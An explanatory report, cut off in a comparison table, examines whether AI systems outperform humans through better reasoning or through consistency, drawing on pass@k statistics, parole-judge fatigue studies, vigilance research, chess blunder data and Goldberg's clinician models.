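# Do AI systems reason better than humans, or only more consistently and for longer?

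## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outscore people at many tasks that need thought, including chess, forecasting and competition mathematics. This lead could come from consistency and endurance alone. People tire, lose concentration, misread questions and judge the same case differently from one day to the next, so a machine that reasoned no better but avoided these lapses would still score higher. The lead could also come from better reasoning, if the machine reaches answers that people would miss even on their best day.

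The strong form of the claim is that steadiness explains all of AI's lead, so machines would have no advantage if people reasoned without lapses, while the weak form is that it explains most of the lead. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg stated an early version of the idea in 1970, when he compared clinicians' diagnoses with those of statistical models of the same clinicians. The opposing view is that machines can solve problems that no person could, however rested, patient and well equipped. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, though, that few real-world tasks allow such an advantage.

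Calling an AI system "superhuman" does not establish whether it reasons better than humans or only more consistently and for longer. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that the language benchmarks of its day could not show whether machines or people were ahead.

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason in steps. *Reliability* is how often a reasoner succeeds at problems it is able to solve. *Competence* is the set of problems it can solve at all, given rest, repeated attempts and checking. *Noise* is random variation in judgements that is unrelated to the truth, and *bias* is systematic error in the same direction each time. If a doctor's estimates of survival scatter randomly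 around the truth, averaging ten independent estimates removes most of the error, but averaging does not correct a doctor who always adds three months. Noise therefore makes a reasoner less reliable, while a bias that survives rest, repetition and checking limits its competence. A machine without that bias would reason better than people in a way that consistency alone would not explain.

### Competence and performance

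Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a creature knows from what it manages to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965 for speakers of a language, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with three nested clauses because it exceeds their working memory, even though they know the grammar. But if they can't understand Mandarin, they lack the knowledge itself. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Counting mistakes would therefore rank them above people, but they would be ahead only in consistency, because the people know the rules they break.

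Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This report uses a similar definition but measures competence by problems solved, whatever internal process produces the solutions.

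Psychologists test whether a failure reflects a missing ability by removing other obstacles and testing again. Infants who drop their toys may seem not to know that unsupported objects fall, but acting on that knowledge takes motor control they lack. When experimenters instead showed them objects floating in mid-air, the infants stared longer, as if surprised, which suggests that they did expect the objects to fall. Firestone contrasts this with the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom people raised and taught sign language to see whether only the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired syntax, so the gap remained even when he didn't need to speak.

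Replying to the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, Alan Turing (1950) drew a related distinction between "errors of functioning" and "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion is a false statement that the machine outputs, and it can occur without any fault. A machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction will sometimes draw wrong ones while working perfectly. Among people, a tired clerk who drops a digit makes something like an error of functioning, while a careful economist who extrapolates from too few cases makes an error of conclusion. In these terms, the strong claim is that machines outperform people only because people make more errors of functioning.

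The parallel fails in one case. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next even when the hardware works correctly. Turing would have had to class that failure as an error of conclusion, but by the definitions above it is a lapse of reliability.

### Raising the human side

The infant experiments suggest a test for the claim about AI. Researchers could take people whom a machine has beaten, remove whatever held them back, and see how much of the gap closes. This would compare the machine with a *best-effort human baseline*, the performance of people who are rested, have ample time, and may check their work and pool their answers.

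Suppose a person and a machine each try 100 problems. On one ordinary attempt, the person solves 60 and the machine solves 90. At best effort, the person solves 80. Of the machine's 30-point lead, 20 points are then reliability, because the person could solve those problems but didn't on the ordinary attempt. The other 10 points are competence. The strong form of the claim fails, because the person's best-effort score would have to reach 90. If all of the reliability counts as steadiness, the weak form holds, because steadiness accounts for two thirds of the lead.

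These totals don't show which problems each side solved, though. If people solve 80 out of 100 problems and the machine solves 90, the machine might solve all 80 that people solve and 10 more. Or it might solve 20 that people can't, but fail on 10 that they can. The totals differ by 10 either way, but in the second case the machine solves twice as many problems that people can't. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the results problem by problem.

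Real results show the same thing. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared a language model before and after extra training in using a search tool. Without search, both versions solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts, but each solved three that the other never did. Some of that difference may be luck, because a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time. Even two runs of the same system can differ. On the 48 extremely hard mathematics problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight between them, so each run missed two that the other solved.

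One run, then, understates a machine's competence just as one attempt understates a person's. Improving the conditions for only the human is right when the question is where an observed lead came from, but comparing competence outright requires improving them for both sides. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which people had beaten language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Given a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. The comparison also depends on what counts as the machine. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat an AI agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A score for the two together is a poor guide to how the model alone would do against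 someone with only a pencil.

A contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows how hard it is to measure human ability fairly when comparing people with AI. The research institute Epoch AI gave eight teams, made up of about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from its FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that later ones have far surpassed, scored 22%. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, that was more than the average team's score but less than the teams' combined score, which credits a problem if any team solved it. By the combined score, people still had the greater competence. But that score makes people look better than they were, because it assumes someone could have told the right team's answer from the wrong ones. The time limit makes them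 look worse, because it allowed less than twelve minutes per problem.

The human baseline can also be set too high. People with unlimited time and paper could in principle carry out any computation by hand, so a baseline without limits would make the claim impossible to refute. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of people, their time and their tools before anyone looks at the machine's score.

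Some of an AI system's lead may come from neither reliability nor competence. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a model can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without being better at the ability itself. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may have found a shortcut. One skin-cancer classifier relied on whether a ruler was in the photograph, because doctors more often photograph malignant growths with a ruler beside them. Points gained in these ways will count as competence in the best-effort test unless someone has ruled these explanations out.

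### What repetition can show

Repeated attempts are a direct way to separate reliability from competence. If a reasoner gets a problem right with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers who test language models call this second probability pass@k, so pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. With a 60% chance per attempt, five attempts all fail about 1% of the time, so someone who can recognise a right answer will get one about 99% of the time. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't raise the chance of getting a right answer.

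Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, imagine one model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have the same pass@1, but after five attempts the first has solved about 97% of the problems, while the second is still at 50%.

In practice nobody knows *p*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the standard way to estimate pass@*k*, which is to run the model *n* times, count the *c* successes, and compute 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With three successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula gives 83%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

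All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (2026) stresses for code-writing models. The assumption is less likely to hold for people. Someone with a false belief about probability will bring it to all five attempts, and five colleagues who learned from the same textbook may share it, so pooling can raise a human score by less than the formula predicts.

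The other assumption is that someone can recognise the right answer. Without that, much of the gain from repeated attempts disappears. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, five attempts have a 99% chance of including the right answer, but a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time. At 40% per attempt, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single try. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a similar gap on real problems. As attempts increased, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose past 95%, while majority voting and two other ways of picking an answer levelled off at around 100 attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), one selection method closed only about an eighth of the gap between the share of problems that voting got right and the share with a correct answer among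 the 16 attempts. A best effort should therefore improve people's results more in mathematics, where they can check a proof, than in forecasting, where the answer may arrive a year later.

Guessing can also inflate pass@k when a model gets many attempts. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, on which a model reached a perfect pass@k after about 8,000 attempts. They prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a stated share of attempts, such as 20% or 80%. Some rare correct answers do come from sound reasoning, however. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read a model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound chain of steps for 24 of them.

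Yue and colleagues used repeated attempts to compare AI models with each other. They tested whether reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers, adds new abilities as well as raising scores. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained versions overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the untrained version of a mid-sized model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Training had made the models more reliable but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Zhai and colleagues found the reverse on questions where a model needs the results of one search to choose the terms of the next. The trained model solved 81 of 100 problems at least once and the untrained one 77; training added five problems and lost one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from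 A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also reports that training widened the set of solvable problems on logic puzzles. These were small models, and a net gain of four problems is thin evidence, but a higher score can clearly come from either greater reliability or new abilities.

### Stronger senses of "better"

If part of a machine's lead remains even against the best human effort, the machine may be better in any of three ways. It may solve problems that people have not solved, use a method that people had not thought of, or solve a problem in a way that people cannot follow even after seeing the solution.

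Solving a problem that people have not solved is the least demanding test for a machine, because people might have been able to solve it too. Some problems stay open because hardly anyone has worked on them, and a machine might solve one by applying a textbook technique to a million cases.

Finding a new method is a different achievement, and it can happen on a problem that people solved long ago. It is hard to say how new a method is. Turing answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". An unfamiliar method doesn't count against a machine either. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a machine that adds by a general procedure is competent even if no human adds that way, while one that only looks up sums in a giant memorised table is not. If people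 can learn a machine's new method once they have seen it, their own competence grows and the machine's advantage shrinks.

The strongest form of the claim is that AI systems can reason in ways people could not follow even when shown. It is also the hardest to establish, since a solution that nobody understands might be wrong. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* raises the problem of how to judge systems on tasks that people cannot complete. Sometimes an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with the factors of a large number. A proof of ten million trivial lines would also defeat any reader, but only through lack of stamina, so it would be evidence that a system can reason for longer, not that it reasons better.

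Speed and breadth of knowledge do not fit neatly into this scheme. Doing a year's work in an hour does not make a machine more consistent than a person, and the machine need not be reasoning differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists speed as its own type of superintelligence, separate from the collective and quality types. Speed also matters a good deal. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that the consequences of a fact come to mind as soon as the fact does, and so to see no merit in working them out.

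One long attempt can solve problems that many short attempts cannot. Zhai and colleagues give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. An agent that may search only once per attempt cannot look up the director and then the nationality, no matter how many times it starts over. Similarly, a person who works for five separate hours, starting afresh each time, may never finish what they could in five consecutive hours. A search engine also can't fully replace breadth of knowledge. A biologist can use one to find almost any single fact, but she won't look for a theorem from topology that she doesn't know she needs. A topologist on her team might supply it.

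A best-effort baseline favors the steadiness claim because it gives people extra time and colleagues as well as sleep. In the example of the 100 problems, rest and a second look might raise the human score from 60 to 70, and further weeks and colleagues' answers might raise it to 80. All 20 points count as reliability as defined, since people could solve those problems, but only the first 10 are steadiness in the ordinary sense. If only those 10 are counted, steadiness accounts for a third of the machine's lead, and even the weak form of the claim is false.

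## How much do fatigue, inattention and emotion cost human reasoners?

The more tiredness, wandering attention and mood impair people's reasoning, the more rest and a second look would reduce a machine's lead. Some of the measured effects are large, but the best-known figure is among the least reliable.

### Tired judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a famous study of parole hearings in Israel, recorded 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

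The fall remained after the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, earlier prison terms, months served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. They suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving things as they are. Rulings for the prisoner took longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and came with written verdicts almost twice as long. But nobody measured the judges' fatigue directly, and the fall to zero depends on how much of each session one counts. With only 80% of the cases in each session, the drop was about 45 percentage points. Of 16 parole board members the researchers surveyed, 15 thought that a case's place in the order made no difference, and the other thought that prisoners did better late in a session.

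The comparison works only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed attorneys and a parole judge, gathered data on another 227 decisions, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was still as steep.

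Glöckner also thought the effect was too big for fatigue to explain. He converted it into a standardised effect size, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can compare unlike studies. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The parole effect was 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people for the kind of mental depletion that supposedly affected the judges, they found an effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, raised the same objection.

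To see what else could produce such a fall, Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires or makes mistakes. She has about an hour per session and won't start a case she expects to run over. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases that deserve refusal would still fit, but only 12% of those that deserve approval. She therefore mostly issues refusals at the end of a session and opens the next one with the long case she put off. Her approval rate fell from about 45% to zero. When Glöckner assumed that she could not guess a case's length in advance, the drop shrank to about 15 points and came mainly from the original study's practice of discarding the last 5% of cases in each session. He concedes that time management explains only part of the pattern, because the real approval rates started at 65%, even first thing in the morning.

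Two of the original researchers have since studied new data from the same parole system. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings, including those at the ends of sessions. Approvals fell from about 60% to around 30%. Lawyers did not account for the decline, and there was little sign that time management was its main cause. The effect is probably real, but about half as large as in the famous original study, and the evidence still comes from one parole system and an overlapping team.

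A harsher parole ruling is not necessarily worse, and there is no set of correct decisions to compare it with. Meier and colleagues instead looked at who later returned to prison. They treated a prisoner's place in the queue as nearly random and estimated that each extra percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If that is right, and if the purpose of parole is to reduce reoffending, many of the late refusals were mistakes.

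Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, observes that writers on AI in law cite the hungry judge effect to argue for automated decision aids, although the effect's validity is doubtful. Even the smaller effect gives that argument little support, because more frequent breaks might also remove it.

### Lost sleep and long shifts

Sleep loss allows a cleaner test because experimenters can impose it and use tasks with right answers. It seems to impair simple attention much more than reasoning. In a 2010 meta-analysis of experiments on short-term sleep deprivation, Julian Lim and David Dinges found a large effect on lapses in simple attention, but the effect on accuracy in reasoning tasks was small and not statistically significant.

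Later experiments had similar results. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found that both repeated short nights and a complete loss of sleep harmed sustained attention more than working memory. The working memory test was an *n*-back task, in which people see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item *n* steps earlier. Making this task harder did not increase the harm from sleep loss. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, which used very short smartphone tests, also found a larger effect on simple attention than on any other cognitive measure.

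Sleep loss impairs learning more than reasoning. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* reports an impairment of 0.62 standard deviations when people lose sleep before learning something, and 0.28 when they lose it afterwards. A sleepless student would therefore have more trouble learning a new theorem than her reasoning scores suggest. Ordinary tiredness may also matter, since Meier and colleagues cite two studies in which students scored lower on tests taken later in the day.

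Radiologists work long hours at a job that needs both attention and expert judgement. Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before any clinical work and once after a full day of it. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that their accuracy was at least 4% lower after the day's work. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that accuracy fell more for trainees than for senior radiologists, and that older studies of lung nodule detection had conflicting results on whether it fell late in the day.

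Overnight shifts look worse. *Errors in Radiology* describes a study of trainees working 12-hour nights, in which 29% of all errors fell in the last two hours. If the workload was steady, trainees made errors about twice as often in those two hours as in the first ten. A hospital may be able to prevent this. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes one that caps shifts at 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Its emergency reports needed correction no more often at night than by day. But the night staff also had fewer reports to read, about 20 an hour compared with 26 by day, so rest may not be the only reason.

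### Long watches

Attention fades even in people who have slept. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for rare, brief signals missed more of them as the watch went on, and that the decline was well established after the first half hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. The decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline Mackworth found, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

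An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from background, or only more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. It assumes that the observer receives some amount of evidence at each moment, more on average when a signal is present, and reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence with a signal and without one, measured in standard deviations.

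Suppose *d*′ is 2 and the threshold lies halfway between the averages. The observer then catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm 16% of the time when there is no signal. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%, even though the observer can tell signals from background as well as before.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become less sensitive to signals or raise their threshold for reporting them. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed more than ten studies in which sensitivity held steady. He also reviewed a smaller group in which it fell, all of which used a clock whose hand occasionally paused. People may also look away or daydream, which lowers hits and false alarms together. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the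 other two changes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that the usual tasks also produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates of either sensitivity or threshold. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still describe the decline in detection as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause as a central open problem.

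Whatever the cause, breaks can restore much of the performance, so the loss is in reliability. But this loss is weak evidence about reasoning, because watching for a flash of light doesn't require any. The parole judges may have changed in a similar way, by requiring more evidence before they would release someone, while still weighing that evidence as well as before.

### Mood

Emotion can also change how people decide when the facts stay the same. The economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan reported in 2018 that juvenile-court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after their former university's football team unexpectedly lost. The defendants had nothing to do with the game, so this is a clear case of noise. But such findings can be fragile. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian linked hot days to harsher rulings by US immigration judges, but the effect disappeared when the legal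 scholar Holger Spamann corrected errors in their data and added more cases.

Evidence also suggests that people reason worse without emotion. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Antoine Bechara studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps connect emotion with choice. These patients often did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions in their lives. In one experiment, players repeatedly picked cards from four decks. Two decks paid large rewards but carried even larger losses, while the other two paid less but produced a net gain over time. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. The patients kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings steer people away from bad options, sometimes before they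 can say why.

Critics have offered other explanations for both halves of this result. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely during the game and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to prefer them, so an unconscious feeling need not have guided them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noted that the bad decks pay out generously at first, so players have to learn a preference and then reverse it. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage chose as well as healthy people did. The patients' poor choices in the original game may therefore have come from difficulty reversing a preference rather than from a missing emotion.

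The findings from the football study and the card game are compatible, because a feeling about the decision at hand may help, while one left over from a football match does not. A machine without moods avoids these leftover feelings. It is unclear whether it also lacks something useful, because results from the card game have not shown that good decisions depend on feeling.

### Where chess players go wrong

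Measuring fatigue and mood one at a time doesn't reveal what share of all human errors they cause. That would require a large set of decisions with known right answers, and a record of who was deciding, how long they had and how hard each decision was. Chess endings nearly meet these requirements, because computers have worked out the result of best play from every position with six or fewer pieces and stored it in a *tablebase*. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase to score 24.6 million moves from an amateur chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments between the world's strongest players. It defined a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

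Their main measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders. If nine of the ten legal moves would give up a win, the share is 0.9. This crude measure mattered more than skill. Among amateurs, raising the share by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did, even though a player rated 600 points above an opponent almost always wins. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often when the share was 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did when it was 0.3.

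The researchers then trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered. Half of the moves in the sample were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time using only the difficulty of the position, 55% using only the two players' ratings, and 53% using only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings or time to difficulty didn't improve the prediction. For the tournament players, the program was right 77% of the time using difficulty alone. Skill did matter among players who faced exactly the same position. For them, the program was right 62% of the time using a player's rating and 54% using the times left.

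Lapses alone would make blunders more common in difficult positions, because a lapse does more damage where most moves are bad. If an inattentive player picks a move at random, blunders should rise in proportion to the share of bad moves, so a position at 0.9 should produce 1.8 times as many as one at 0.5. The real curve is much steeper. Anderson and colleagues fitted it with a model in which a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular bad one. If *β* is the share of bad moves, the blunder rate is then *β*/(*c* − (*c* − 1)*β*). For the amateurs, the best fit was a *c* of about 15, which gives a blunder rate of about 6% at 0.5 and 38% at 0.9, six times as high. For the elite players, *c* was about 100, and the rate rises from 1% to 8%. Random lapses alone would not produce that pattern, so difficult positions must also mislead players who are paying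 attention.

In several common positions, stronger players blundered away a forced win more often than weaker players did. Inattention is a poor explanation, because it would have to affect the stronger players more. They may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in those positions, which would be a bias.

The hard positions may still have been within the players' competence. The timing results come from games in which each player had three minutes in total, and someone who goes wrong in a few seconds might find the right move in an hour. Extra time on the clock made little difference beyond about ten seconds, but the study could not test the effect of an hour. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, presumably because they did not know what to play. The study also did not measure fatigue or mood. Its result therefore weakens the claim that steadiness would have prevented most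 of these errors, but it does not show how many of them ample time would have prevented.

### Which tasks lose most

In the earlier example of 100 problems, the machine solved 90 and the person 60. If a day's work lowers the person's accuracy about as much as it lowered the radiologists', the person would solve two to four more problems when fresh. Tiredness would then explain at most about an eighth of the machine's lead.

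Fatigue, inattention and emotion can ruin a long piece of work even if they only slightly raise the chance of a mistake at each step. Suppose a person doing a 100-step calculation has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. Without checking, the calculation will be right 37% of the time. If tiredness doubles the chance of a mistake to 2%, that falls to 13%. Checking can restore most of the lost accuracy, but it takes time, and a tired checker may miss the same mistake twice.

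Fatigue, inattention and emotion are therefore likely to harm human reasoning most when people watch for rare events, work through the night or carry out long sequences of steps that nobody checks. They are also a risk when people decide many similar cases in a row and refusing or doing nothing is always the easy option. They should do the least harm on a single hard problem that a rested person can put down and come back to. If a machine does much better than people on such problems, these factors are unlikely to be the main reason.

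## Does the machine's lead survive when human inconsistency is removed?

Fatigue, mood and other factors may lead an expert to judge the same case differently on different days. Researchers can remove this inconsistency without measuring each cause, then see how much of the machine's lead remains. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed doing this with a copy of the expert that judges consistently. A clinician, he wrote, "lacks the machine's reliability", because boredom, illness and distraction lead him to judge identical cases differently. That variation can only make him less accurate, so the copy should do better than he does.

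### A steadier copy of each judge

The question grew out of a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed studies in which experts and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as students' later success, and concluded that the formulas did better. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he could find no study in which experts predicted better than formulas when both used the same recorded information.

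To see how much of this was inconsistency, Goldberg reanalysed ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated each of 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They based their ratings on the patient's profile of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The patients' own clinicians had diagnosed them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic ("neurosis" was the term for milder conditions, such as chronic anxiety). Goldberg measured the psychologists' accuracy by the correlation between their ratings and these diagnoses, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

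He then modeled each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He chose the weights that best reproduced those ratings, without using the actual diagnoses. If a psychologist usually treated a high score on some scale as a sign of psychosis, her model gave that scale a positive weight and applied the same weight to every patient, even if her own weighting had varied.

A weighted sum also loses any rule such as "a high score here is alarming only if the score there is low". Even so, 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, although clinicians at the time believed that patterns of this kind were especially important for telling psychosis from neurosis. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models were still more accurate 72% of the time.

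### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from the *lens model*, a framework in which people see the world through imperfect clues, as if through a lens. The equation breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses.
- R_e is the predictability of the diagnoses, the correlation between them and the best possible weighted sum of the scores.
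- R_s is the predictability of the judge, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that fits them best. It falls when the judge applies the weights unevenly.
- G is the quality of the judge's weights, the correlation between the judge's weighted sum and the best one.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something true that a weighted sum misses.

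The model of a judge applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its R_s is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. Its accuracy is therefore r_m = G·R_e.

For the typical psychologist, G was .68, R_e was .46, R_s was .77 and C was .08. The first half of the equation is .68 × .46 × .77, or .24, and the second half is .08 × .89 × .64, or .05. The sum is .29, slightly above the actual average of .28 because the inputs are themselves rounded averages. The model's accuracy is .68 × .46, or .31. Perfect consistency raises the first half by .07, but the model loses the .05 that the psychologist gained by noticing things a weighted sum leaves out, so the net gain was only about .03.

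Better weights would have helped more. With the best possible weights (G = 1) and no change in consistency, the typical psychologist would have reached about .40.

The figure of .31 could understate the value of consistency, because a perfect method for removing noise would keep the psychologist's other insights. But noise can account for at most the part of the ratings that the weighted sum leaves unexplained, so a noise-free version of a judge can be no more accurate than r_a divided by R_s. For the typical psychologist, that limit is .28/.77, or about .36.

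### How much of the lead was inconsistency

The machine here was a formula that Goldberg had published in 1965, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others. Its accuracy was .44, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist. Modelling the psychologist raised accuracy to .31, which closed about a fifth of the gap, and even the ceiling of .36 would close only half of it.

Averaging removes random error too. The average of all 29 ratings had an accuracy of .35, which closes .07 of the gap, or 44% of it. Modelling this average did not improve accuracy further (the model scored .33), presumably because little inconsistency remained. On these figures, both forms of the steadiness claim fail, though the weak one fails only narrowly.

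Those shares are approximate because correlations cannot simply be added or subtracted. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, and on that scale averaging recovers 38% of the gap and modelling 15%.

Averaging makes judgments steadier, but it also cancels disagreements between judges who consistently give the scores different weights. Goldberg's data allow a rough estimate of this second effect. Averaging the 29 models, each already perfectly consistent, gave .33 instead of .31, so about .02 of the gain came from cancelling disagreements. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, object to calling such disagreement noise, because it often reflects honest differences in goals, values and training. For the psychologists in Goldberg's study, .35 is a fair best-effort baseline, but not all of the improvement over .28 comes from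 greater consistency.

One psychologist's results give much more support to the claim that the formula leads because it is consistent. This person's accuracy was .36, while the model of the same person reached .43, almost level with the formula, so inconsistency explains nearly the whole gap. But Goldberg could identify this model as the best of the 29 only because he knew the diagnoses. He looked for signs that would have identified it beforehand, such as how predictable a judge was or how closely the judge agreed with the group, and none was reliable.

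*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) later covered many more tasks, combining results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. People's average accuracy was .55, models of them averaged .64, and the best weighted sums averaged .79. Modelling people therefore closed about 38% of the gap between them and the best weighted sums, a larger share than in Goldberg's study but still less than half. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a weighted sum predicts the cases it was fitted to better than it would predict new ones. Experts applied their weights more consistently than novices after the researchers controlled for differences between the tasks, but they did not have better weights and were no more accurate.

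### Random weights

Goldberg's explanation assumes that experts have a sound policy but apply it inconsistently. Dawes pointed out that Goldberg's comparison could not establish this. A model of an expert is more consistent than the expert, but so is any formula, so the expert's policy deserves credit only if it beats other policies applied just as consistently.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan therefore tried random weights. They put each piece of information on a common scale and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each task. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that higher grades, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the average accuracies in five studies. "Best weights" are those that fit the outcomes most closely in hindsight.

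| Prediction | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
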